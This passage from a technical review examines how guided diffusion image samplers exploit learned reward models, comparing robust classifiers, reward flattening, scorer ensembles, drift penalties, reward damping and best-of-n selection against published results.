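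The running average also weakens the guidance early in sampling, because it starts at zero and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for this to keep unreliable early gradients small. After 40 of the 400 sampling steps, the weights in the average add up to only about a third. Part of the benefit could therefore come from weak guidance early on, when the clean estimate is worst. Gradually increasing the guidance strength without averaging would test this.

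On higher-resolution faces, guidance with the repaired classifier raised accuracy, as measured by that same classifier, to over 99%. Class FID improved by 7.5 points, while overall FID worsened by 5.1 points. Vaeth and colleagues observe that male faces changed only slightly, towards features the classifier associates with female faces. Adversarial changes can also be slight and produce near-perfect accuracy. The fall in class FID suggests that some of the change was real, but a separate classifier would have provided a better test.

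The remedies shift computation from training to sampling. Using the clean estimate requires backpropagating through the diffusion network at every sampling step, which a noise-trained classifier avoids. Users who steer with an off-the-shelf reward model already do this backpropagation, so the running average adds almost no computation for them.

### Robustness or stability

No published experiment seems to compare an adversarially trained classifier with a stabilised ordinary one, so the evidence about which property helps is only indirect.

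*Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) suggests that neither training on noisy images nor averaging is essential. With the clean estimate as its input, an off-the-shelf ResNet reached an FID of 7.17, compared with 8.27 for a classifier fine-tuned on noisy images. Switching from the ResNet to the fine-tuned classifier for the last 50 of 250 steps gave an FID of 6.94. The paper links these results to calibration, or how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The ResNet was better calibrated at high noise, and the fine-tuned classifier at low noise.

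*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to overconfidence. An ordinary classifier can be nearly certain of an image's class when the image is only half-formed, so its guidance fades before the details appear.

The results suggest that the gradient first has to contain useful information, which the clean estimate supplies for an ordinary classifier. Averaging then helps by cancelling the parts of the gradient that change at random from step to step, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a reward model's preference for more texture noise. Adversarial training is meant to remove that preference from the reward model, so I expect its advantage over averaging to appear mainly under strong guidance with an exploitable reward. The precision and recall sweep is consistent with this, but it compares robust training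 with ordinary noise training, not with averaging.

### Robust preference rewards

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider an adversarially trained preference model impractical, because it would need a larger network and more labelled data. They make an existing reward model more robust without retraining it, and use it to fine-tune image generators. For an image $x$, they replace the reward with the lowest reward nearby:

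$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The method moves the image a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the reward, then computes the gradient there. A high score on a narrow peak has little influence, because a small step away from the peak lowers the reward sharply. A second version applies the same idea to the generator's weights, and the full method combines the two.

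Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and used PickScore and ImageReward as held-out scorers. ImageReward is the more useful check because PickScore shares a backbone with HPSv2. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Fine-tuning method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | ImageReward gained per point of HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | −0.069 | – |
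| AlignProp | 24.93 | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 0.528 | 0.071 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 0.794 | 0.076 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 0.932 | 0.082 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 0.842 | 0.080 |
| DRTune, flattened reward | 35.57 | 0.903 | 0.081 |

The paper's main results table gives different ImageReward scores for two of the flattened runs, 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. The figures given earlier come from the ablation study and agree better with the improvements the paper describes elsewhere.

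Flattening raised both the training reward and the held-out score with all three methods, so it did more than slow the optimisation down. But ImageReward rose by about the same amount per point of HPSv2.1 with or without flattening, so the flattened runs mostly improved both scores further in the same proportion. This is clearest with AlignProp, because the original version had barely improved on the base model and had little reward to exploit. The steady ratio is still mildly encouraging, since exploitation usually gets worse as the reward rises.

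Flattening had mixed effects on the distance from the original model. It lowered the FID between fine-tuned and original outputs from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL, but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. Kim and Sim also surveyed 17 raters, but they describe the survey as supporting evidence too small for firm conclusions.

The step size is puzzling. They found $\rho = 0.01$ worked best, but for a 512×512 colour image, the formula taken literally changes each value by only about 0.00001, less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Either the code scales the step differently or something other than flatness contributes to the gains.

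Hong and colleagues also address this problem in fine-tuning, using ArtifactReward, a small extra reward model trained on a curated set of images to penalise artefacts. It targets faults that people have already identified, whereas flattening targets any steep part of the reward.

There appears to be no published test of steering a sampler with a robust preference reward, although one may exist. Kawar and colleagues listed robust gradients from CLIP-like models as future work in 2022, and Zhai and colleagues' MIRA constrains the image instead of the reward. Flattening the reward with respect to the image would be easy to try during sampling. The sampler would compute the clean estimate, move it a short distance against the reward gradient, and use the gradient from the new point, which requires one extra pass through the reward model. Perturbing the generator's weights has no direct equivalent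 during sampling because the weights are not being trained. In the AlignProp experiment, flattening with respect to the image alone gave an ImageReward of 0.453, about 85% of the full method's gain, so omitting the weight perturbation might not matter much.

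## Comparisons of reward ensembles

Adversarial training and flattening are meant to repair a single reward model. A reward ensemble steers with several at once, with the aim that an image that exploits one will not exploit the others. In fine-tuning studies, ensembles delay exploitation but don't end it, largely because the popular reward models fail to penalize the same faults. The evidence from sampling is thinner, and it covers the computation an ensemble needs more than how well it prevents exploitation.

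### Three ways to combine scores

As with the held-out gap, the scores first need common units, so the sampler standardises each one against unguided images of the same prompt. Write $z_k$ for the standardised score from scorer $k$ of $K$. The main combination rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar z = \frac1K\sum_k z_k, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_k z_k, \qquad R_{\text{dis}} = \bar z - \gamma\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_k (z_k-\bar z)^2}$$

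The quantity $s$ measures how much the scorers disagree, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. A weighted mean replaces $1/K$ with a different weight for each scorer.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented image | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unguided image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
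| Real improvement | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Exploits scorer A | 6 | 1 | −1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.94 |
| Exploits all three | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.18 |

The mean ranks the image that exploits scorer A above the real improvement because the large gain on A outweighs the loss on C. The minimum rejects this image because its lowest score is below that of a typical unguided image. The disagreement penalty also ranks it below the real improvement for any $\gamma$ above about 0.3. None of these rules rejects the image in the last row.

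The rules also steer differently. The gradient of the mean is the average of the members' gradients. The gradient of the minimum comes entirely from whichever scorer is lowest at that moment, so the direction can jump when a different scorer becomes the lowest. With the disagreement penalty, scorer $k$ gets the weight

$$\frac1K\left(1-\gamma\,\frac{z_k-\bar z}{s}\right)$$

For the image that exploits A, the weights at $\gamma = 1$ are −0.12 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.67 for C. The sampler therefore pushes A's score down slightly and puts the most weight on raising C's. With two scorers and $\gamma = 1$, this rule is identical to taking the minimum of the two scores.

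When an ensemble's reward is its minimum score, one noisy or irrelevant scorer can lower the reward of an image that every other scorer rates highly. Like other remedies, taking the minimum may also just weaken the guidance, so it needs a comparison at matched reward. Most published work on images uses a weighted mean, and there appears to be no published test of guiding an image sampler with the minimum.

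### Why similar scorers add little

Suppose every scorer makes errors of the same size $\sigma$, and the errors of any two scorers have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean then has size

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

If each scorer's error has standard deviation σ, averaging four scorers with independent errors reduces it to 0.5σ. If the errors have a pairwise correlation $\rho$ of 0.7, averaging four scorers reduces it only to 0.88σ, and no number of scorers can bring it below 0.84σ. The value 0.7 is only an illustration, but the correlation is probably high for PickScore and HPSv2, because both start from the ViT-H/14 version of CLIP.

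Steering makes the problem worse than the formula suggests, because it moves images towards whatever raises the combined score. Averaging dilutes the effect of a texture that only one scorer responds to, but it doesn't help when the shared encoder responds to the texture, because every member's gradient then points the same way.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which proposes a general framework for combining models at inference time, concludes that ensemble weights should depend on both the quality of each member and the correlation between members. For example, suppose three scorers are equally accurate, but two have errors that correlate at 0.8 and the third is independent. The ensemble's error is lowest when the correlated scorers get 26% of the weight each and the independent one gets 47%. The principle is sensible but has had little testing on images, and the paper describes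 its experiments as proof of concept.

Adding a scorer to an ensemble also rules it out as an independent check on the results. A remaining scorer that shares a member's backbone is only a weak check. One option is to leave out a whole backbone family, evaluate the results with the omitted scorers, and repeat with a different family left out. But each run then tests a smaller ensemble than the one the user wants.

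### A blind spot that averaging cannot remove

Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scorers, including HPS, on their 202 pairs of clean and flawed images. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the clean image scored higher, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | What it is | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Preference model | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Multimodal language model that scores images | 0.65 |
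| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 0.58 |
| ORM | Multimodal language model that checks the prompt | 0.56 |
| HPS | Preference model | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Quality model | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Quality model | 0.39 |

With 202 pairs, each accuracy has a random error of about 0.035. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA therefore seem to score the images with artefacts higher, and HPS and DeQA perform close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Averaging these scorers with ImageReward and UnifiedReward at equal weights would mostly add noise, or a bias towards artefacts, to the modest signal from those two.

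Hong and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, on several rewards. They added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which is computed by prompting a multimodal language model to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They refined the wording of the question with an automatic search that used about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward's accuracy on the 202 pairs was 0.80, which is too high if any of those pairs were used to refine the question.

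The table shows realism on a benchmark called WISE, with GPT-4o as the judge, for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5697 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.6605 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.5765 | 0.6470 |

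Adding the object detector to HPS helped, but the images still looked oversaturated and had distorted objects. Adding ArtifactReward helped much more, and the detector then gave no extra benefit, so the choice of rewards in the ensemble mattered more than their number.

Stopping HPS training early would need no additional reward model, but on the 7B model it probably could not match the realism score of 0.66 reached with ArtifactReward. HPS training lowered realism there from 0.547 to 0.4745, and the score is unlikely to have reached 0.66 in between. The case against early stopping is weaker on the 1B model, where HPS training raised realism. ArtifactReward also lowered the benchmark's aesthetic score on the 7B model, from 0.6530 to 0.5815, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The judge, GPT-4o, may share some of ArtifactReward's errors, because ArtifactReward's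 backbone is also a multimodal language model.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* shows that scorers can also move in opposite directions. After 400 steps of fine-tuning on CLIP alone, a model's CLIP score rose by 7.27% and its score from ICT, a stronger preference model, rose by 6.16%. Its HPS score fell by 2.78%, and its score from HP, another preference model, fell by 4.38%. An ensemble of only CLIP and ICT would have shown a clear improvement.

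The paper therefore reports the share of images that improve on every scorer, which it calls the joint domination rate. This amounts to applying the minimum rule to the gains. The paper's method reached 47.98% with two scorers and 17.10% with four. If training had no effect and the four scorers were independent, about 6% of images would improve on all four by chance. Guidance papers could easily report the same rate, and it would reveal exploitation that an average gain hides.

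### Using disagreement as a warning

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use an ensemble without steering by it. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on one reward with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares images made for the same prompt. Two auxiliary scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, served only to flag suspicious images:

$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \frac12\Big(w\big(h_1(x)\big) + w\big(h_2(x)\big)\Big)$$

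Here $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ beats on a given scorer, $r$ is the training reward, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the auxiliary scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary scorers gets $U = 0.70$. Using ranks makes scorers with different scales comparable. He and colleagues then applied a KL penalty towards a reference model to only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total.

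The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3, a preference model, was not used in training or flagging. The GRPO rows use a variant that does not divide rewards by their spread.

| Method | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
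| Penalty on flagged images | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Penalty on flagged images, plus diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The runs with no penalty and with the flagged penalty reached almost the same training reward, so this is close to a matched-reward comparison. The flagged penalty recovered about 60% of the HPSv3 score that plain GRPO lost, though part of that recovery may be because He and colleagues also updated the reference model during training. They list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" metrics, but gains on those two are weaker evidence because they used both to help choose which images to penalise.

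He and colleagues also trained on a weighted sum of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with their own method. This shows how much adding rewards slows the gain in text accuracy, but not whether the summed reward would have produced better images at the same text accuracy.

### Several rewards delay exploitation

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* finds that training on GenEval alone soon leads the model to generate the requested objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes. But these shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so the paper recommends early stopping even with several rewards.

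In the paper, training on an ensemble slowed the gain on each reward. After 300 iterations on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 55%, 78% and 71% of the gains it made when trained on each reward separately. These figures don't measure whether the ensemble reduced exploitation, because all three scores were training rewards. The paper's evidence that it did is a set of example images.

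The same paper found that a KL penalty makes little difference at comparable reward, which contradicts the common view, stated in *Diffusion Blend* (2025), that the penalty prevents over-optimisation. The GARDO results do not settle the disagreement, because they compare runs with different GenEval scores. The run with a penalty on every image had an HPSv3 of 10.17 and a GenEval score of 0.81, while the run without one had an HPSv3 of 6.91 and a GenEval score of 0.94. The unpenalised run's images might have looked just as good when it passed 0.81.

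At best, a KL penalty produces the reward-tilted distribution, which helps explain why the penalty might not be enough. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two images, such as one with a plain background and one with a rich background, their relative probability depends only on the reward, as He and colleagues point out. The penalty should help more against artefacts, which the reference model rarely produces. The shortcuts in *Explicit Critic Guidance* are mostly simplified scenes and recurring styles, the kind of on-manifold exploitation that a KL penalty is worst at preventing. The finding also rests on visual comparison, without published measurements, so it is too early to conclude that a KL penalty never helps at equal reward.

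### What carries over to guidance

Hong and colleagues' test of 202 pairs carries over best to guidance because it tests the scorers themselves, regardless of how they are used. A scorer that can't tell a distorted tennis racket from a normal one will not steer a sampler away from distortion. But the artefacts may differ. Guidance might add fine texture more often than extra limbs, and the scorers could be more or less accurate on texture.

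The training results carry over less well to guidance. Hong and colleagues, He and colleagues and *Explicit Critic Guidance* all used reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores of finished images. Guidance usually follows a scorer's gradient on a blurry clean estimate, so it is more exposed to adversarial patterns, and many of the same patterns probably fool scorers with a common backbone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* is closer to guidance because it backpropagates through its reward models, but it scores generated images instead of clean estimates. Ordinary guidance also cannot use rules such as GenEval's, which are among the most independent ensemble members but provide no useful gradient. However, guidance takes only a few dozen to a thousand steps on one image and leaves the model unchanged, so gradual drift towards a favourite style may be less of a problem.

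Switching guidance off partway through sampling is closely analogous to early stopping. GARDO's warning signal could also be used during sampling, where the sampler would generate a batch for each prompt, compute $U$ on the clean estimates, and weaken the guidance for images whose target reward ranks far above their other scores. There appears to be no published test of this.

### Combining rewards during sampling

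Guided sampling can exploit a single preference model. When Dandapanthula and Boffi steered the FLUX model with ImageReward, ordinary guidance failed to produce the split diorama requested in one prompt, and in a market scene it brightened the lamps while washing out the rest. These individual examples don't show how often this happens or whether a second reward model would have prevented it.

The most detailed study of several rewards during sampling is *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), in which Yao et al. steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 with weighted sums of rewards. The method needs no reward gradients. At each step, it works as follows:

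1. The sampler draws $N = 30$ random noise vectors $z_n$ and adds each, scaled to the step's noise level, to the predicted mean.
2. It computes a clean estimate from each of the 30 results, decodes it into an image and scores it.
3. It averages the noise vectors, weighting each by its reward, to estimate the direction that raises the reward.
4. It moves the predicted mean in that direction.

A user who wants to see several trade-offs between two rewards has to repeat this for each set of weights. With $T$ steps, $M$ rewards and $L$ sets of weights, of which $M$ use only one reward, the total is $NTM(L-M+1)$ reward evaluations. For 50 steps, two rewards and six sets of weights, this is 15,000 evaluations per prompt.

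The soup method saves evaluations early in sampling, when the differently weighted runs are still close together. It computes one search direction for each reward, corrects it for the small distance between runs, and interpolates to get the directions for the other weights.

| Method | Reward evaluations per prompt | Minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum throughout | 15,000 | 28.8 |
| Soup for the first 20 of 50 steps | 10,200 | 21.1 |
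| Soup for all 50 steps | 3,000 | 9.7 |

These times cover all six images. Using the soup for 20 steps gave results close to the weighted sum, but using it for all 50 reduced quality somewhat. The soup saves no time for a single blend of rewards, because it still needs a search direction for each reward.

The running time depends much more on the number of images decoded than on the scorers. By calculation, the three rows require decoding about 9,000, 6,600 and 3,000 images, and their times are almost exactly proportional to these counts. In a separate timing with the aesthetic predictor and HPSv2, decoding took 9.0 of the 9.7 minutes and scoring took 0.3. A second scorer that reuses the same images therefore adds little time. The same should hold for gradient guidance with a mean, because the scorers' gradients can be added at the image before a single backward pass through the decoder and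 the diffusion network.

The results on held-out scorers are mixed. The table shows runs that blended the aesthetic predictor with HPSv2 on animal prompts.

| Weight on the aesthetic predictor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (unguided: 0.2190) | 0.2300 | 0.2291 | 0.2277 | 0.2236 | 0.2189 | 0.2142 |
| CLIP score (unguided: 0.2574) | 0.2571 | 0.2566 | 0.2591 | 0.2545 | 0.2445 | 0.2324 |

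Steering with the aesthetic predictor alone lowered both held-out scores, and giving HPSv2 more than half the weight recovered most or all of the loss. The blends also scored slightly better than a mixture of images from the two single-reward runs would have. But PickScore was highest with HPSv2 alone, and even that gain is weak evidence of better images because PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone. Adding the aesthetic score to HPSv2 did not make the signal more trustworthy.

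When the two rewards were the aesthetic score and compressibility, which favours images that compress into small files, HPSv2 was lower at all six weightings (0.2401 to 0.2680) than without guidance (0.2731).

Newer work changes the weights as sampling proceeds. *RewardFlow* (2026) combines scores for overall preference, individual objects and regions, and a question-answering model's response to a question about the prompt. It sets the weights according to the prompt's content and the current step, and adds a KL term. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng et al. (2026) blend the denoising steps of models fine-tuned on separate rewards instead of summing reward gradients. One version adds no computation during sampling. The method requires fine-tuning beforehand, so any exploitation learned then would carry over into the blend.

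None of these sampling results includes a clear comparison between an ensemble and a single scorer at lower guidance strength. A fair test needs to match the two methods on a score that both raise. For example, an evaluator could steer one sampler with HPSv2 alone and another with HPSv2, ImageReward and an artefact detector, adjust the guidance strengths until both reach the same HPSv2 score, and then compare the images using human ratings and scorers outside the ensemble.

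## Comparisons of drift penalties and corrected sampling

Drift penalties and corrected sampling leave the scorer unchanged, whereas ensembles and robust training try to fix it. If either drift penalties or corrected sampling works well, a shell constraint or a better scorer may be unnecessary. So far there is little evidence that these two methods beat weaker guidance, and keeping the best of several unguided images is a surprisingly strong baseline.

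### MIRA and direct noise optimisation

Direct noise optimisation (DNO) generates a complete image, computes its reward, and uses the gradient to adjust the random noise that produced the image. It then generates again from the adjusted noise, rather than steering the image step by step. Zhai and colleagues ran 50 such rounds of 100 sampling steps each, which took about five minutes per image.

DNO already penalises unlikely noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a toy linear sampler, in which the KL divergence between two outputs is proportional to the squared distance between their noise vectors. A strict enough limit on how far the noise moves would therefore control drift in this sampler, but how strict it has to be depends on the network.

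MIRA penalises drift in the images instead. It adjusts the noise $z$ to minimise

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0 \mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0)\big)$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody can compute this KL term for images, so MIRA replaces it with $S_0 - S$. Here $S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\|s(x_t)\|^2$ adds up the squared length of the network's score (its predicted noise, rescaled) over the run, and $S_0$ is the same sum for the original noise.

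This substitute is a questionable measure of drift. In the published algorithm, $S_0$ is a constant, so minimising $S_0 - S$ is the same as maximising $S$. The penalty can become negative, which a KL divergence can't, and nothing in it pulls the noise back towards $z_0$. It may still discourage bad images, but for reasons outside the KL argument.

Zhai and colleagues also use the substitute to measure drift, so MIRA's near-zero drift on that measure is partly a result of its design. CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP features, is a better check. They computed it against 900 unguided images and got 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

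The table shows results for 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic predictor as the target reward. DyMO is another method that needs no fine-tuning.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIPScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.04 | 5.367 | – |
| Best of 50 unguided images | 1.64 | 6.111 | 24.07 |
| DyMO | 0.85 | 5.720 | 25.40 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.044 | 22.96 |
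| MIRA | 5 | 5.646 | 25.96 |

DNO clearly exploits the reward. Its aesthetic score rose by 3.7, but its CLIPScore is the lowest in the table, and GPT-4o preferred its images to unguided ones in only 42% of pairs.

MIRA avoids this, but its target reward rose by only 0.28, about 8% of DNO's gain. If DNO's gains came evenly, it would reach MIRA's score after about four of its 50 rounds, with little time to drift. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early would raise CLIPScore and lower the reward, but they don't compare MIRA with DNO stopped at the same reward. The comparison with DyMO comes closest to matching rewards. DyMO has a slightly higher aesthetic score than MIRA and a slightly lower CLIPScore, and it takes about a sixth of the time. GPT-4o showed no clear preference between the two (54% for MIRA, with a standard error of 8.5 points).

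The evidence for MIRA is better with two artificial rewards, image brightness and darkness. MIRA kept about 85% of DNO's gain on these rewards, and GPT-4o preferred MIRA in 78% of brightness pairs and 64% of darkness pairs. However, GPT-4o had instructions to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and completely white or black images, which are DNO's typical faults.

Zhai and colleagues also surveyed 100 volunteers on up to 50 image pairs per comparison. MIRA won 80% of the votes against DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 56% on SDXL, a larger model. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 56% could run from 42% to 70%. The 80% result is clearly not due to chance, but it compares two methods with very different reward scores.

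Most of these results are single operating points. Only the darkness reward was tested with a sweep of $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ lowered the reward and raised CLIPScore. Optimising less would do the same, so the comparison would also need a matching curve for DNO.

### Reward that rises with more sampling steps

In another test, Zhai and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps and kept optimisation rounds fixed. DNO's aesthetic score rose steadily with more steps, while MIRA's fell only slightly. They interpret a reward that keeps rising with sampling computation as a sign of exploitation.

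I don't think this inference holds. The sampler adds fresh noise at every step and DNO adjusts all of it, so doubling the number of steps doubles the number of values it can tune, from about 0.8 million at 50 steps to 1.6 million at 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With more values to tune, an optimiser can find more reward, whether or not the improvement is real.

More steps can also raise a reward without any steering, as happened with Lee and Pak's ImageReward scores. A flat line is equally ambiguous, because a method that did not use the reward at all would also produce one. MIRA had gained so little reward that its line could not have moved much.

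The step test would be informative if a held-out score were plotted next to the target. If both rose with the number of steps, the extra computation probably helped, and if only the target rose, exploitation would be the better explanation. DNO's low CLIPScore is already evidence that it exploits the reward, so the step test adds little.

### Reward damping

Dandapanthula and Boffi keep ordinary guidance and change only its strength over time. Their time $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, and their schedule is

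$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\sigma^2_{1|t}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{1|t} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}$$

The quantity $\sigma^2_{1|t}$ is the variance of the finished image given the noisy state, assuming the images follow a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

To derive the formula, suppose that the finished image, given the current state, has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and that the reward is $r = -(x-a)^2$. The exact rule uses the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over finished images, which is $-\lambda(m-a)^2/(1+2\lambda v)$ plus a constant. Ordinary guidance uses the reward at the mean, which gives $-\lambda(m-a)^2$. The exact gradient is therefore the ordinary one divided by $1+2\lambda v$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio of the exact gradient to the ordinary one starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through, and ends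 at 1.

Damping needs no extra network passes, because it only adds a formula for the sampler to evaluate at each step. But real images aren't Gaussian and real rewards aren't quadratic, so $\sigma$ has to be tuned. Dandapanthula and Boffi used 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 depending on the prompt, and searching for those values takes extra compute.

The damping experiments used the FLUX.1 model, with six prompts and four images per condition. The rewards were ImageReward, the blueness of the image, and the brightness of one circular region relative to the rest. Ordinary guidance brightened the region by removing a welder from the scene, and it turned a fox's orange fur blue. With damping, the welder stayed and the fox kept its colour. The results are shown only as pictures, without reward or realism scores.

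The settings also make the pictures hard to interpret. The last column below applies the formula to the published settings.

| Picture | Reward | Ordinary guidance, $\lambda$ | Weaker guidance, $\lambda$ | Damped guidance, $\lambda_t$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welder | Regional brightness | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Artist | Blueness | 50 | 30 | 33 |
| Fox | Blueness | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Archaeologist | ImageReward | 100 | 50 | 18 |
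| Miner | ImageReward | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Market | ImageReward | 50 | 30 | 67 |

The damped strength stays within about 5 of its starting value until $t = 0.8$, and the sampler applies guidance at only five steps, apparently near the beginning, so in most of these runs damping was probably almost the same as constant, weaker guidance. Damped guidance was weaker than the "weaker guidance" baseline for four of the six pictures and about equal to it for the artist. Only for the market picture was damped guidance stronger than ordinary guidance, so that picture is the best evidence that the schedule itself matters.

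One FLUX.1 experiment does have numerical results, with 20 images per condition. The reward was a question-answering model's estimate of the probability that the image clearly shows a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability for a single image and for the best of several.

| Method | Single image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
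| Ordinary guidance, one particle | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Ordinary guidance, eight particles | 0.776 | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance, one particle | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it targeted, so the result shows failed steering rather than reward exploitation. Damping fixed this, but its advantage over no guidance (0.826 against 0.781) is within the error bars. The comparison did not use any other scorer to evaluate the images.

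Damping compares well with eight-particle guidance, which takes 37 to 76 seconds per image, compared with 11 to 23 for one particle. But an unguided image takes 7 to 15 seconds, so a user could generate two, keep the better one, and get 0.857 in about the time that damped guidance takes to reach 0.826.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection generates $n$ images and keeps the one with the highest reward. This determines which kind of image to start from, whereas damping corrects how far guidance pushes an image.

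Suppose half of the images a model makes for a prompt have a correctly spelled sign and half don't, and the reward is 0 for a correct sign and $-R$ otherwise. Small changes to an image don't change the reward, so its gradient is zero and guidance does nothing. Damping multiplies that gradient by a positive number, so it stays zero. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that guidance in a setting like this produces the right kind of image half the time, however many particles it uses, while best-of-n succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. A sample from the exact tilted distribution would be correct with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$.

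Real rewards usually have some gradient, but it mostly points to improvements near the current image. If a different composition would score much better, guidance has no good way to reach it late in sampling.

Selection can also overshoot. Dandapanthula and Boffi trained a small model on a two-dimensional checkerboard and rewarded points near one location. Their results can be compared with exact samples from the tilted distribution.

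| Method | Average reward | Spread of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, one particle | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, eight particles | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided samples | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided samples | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 damped samples | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Best of 4 reached a higher reward than exact tilting, with less than a quarter of the spread. Adding damping brought it back close to the target. But best of 2 without damping came almost as close with half the samples, so damping here partly undoes the effect of a large $n$.

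Unlike gradient methods, best-of-n on unguided images has the same KL divergence from the original distribution for any reward model without ties, given n. By direct calculation, this divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 2.9 nats for 50 images. Selection adds no gradient artefacts, though it can still favour realistic images that exploit the reward.

The same bound limits how high a reward best-of-n can reach. In Zhai and colleagues' tests with learned rewards (the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore), best of 50 scored higher than MIRA on all three and took a third of the time. With the brightness reward, best of 50 only improved the score from −0.123 to 0.105 because the base model almost never produces very bright images, while MIRA reached 0.805.

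### Particle sampling with tempering

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine gradient guidance with repeated selection. Their method, DAS, runs several candidate images, called particles, side by side. It aims at the tilted distribution $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, so $1/\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$. At each step:

1. Each particle takes a guided step, with the reward gradient multiplied by a tempering factor $\tau_t$ that grows from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end.
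2. The sampler gives each particle the weight

$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1}) - \tau_t \hat r(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

3. When the weights become too uneven, it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

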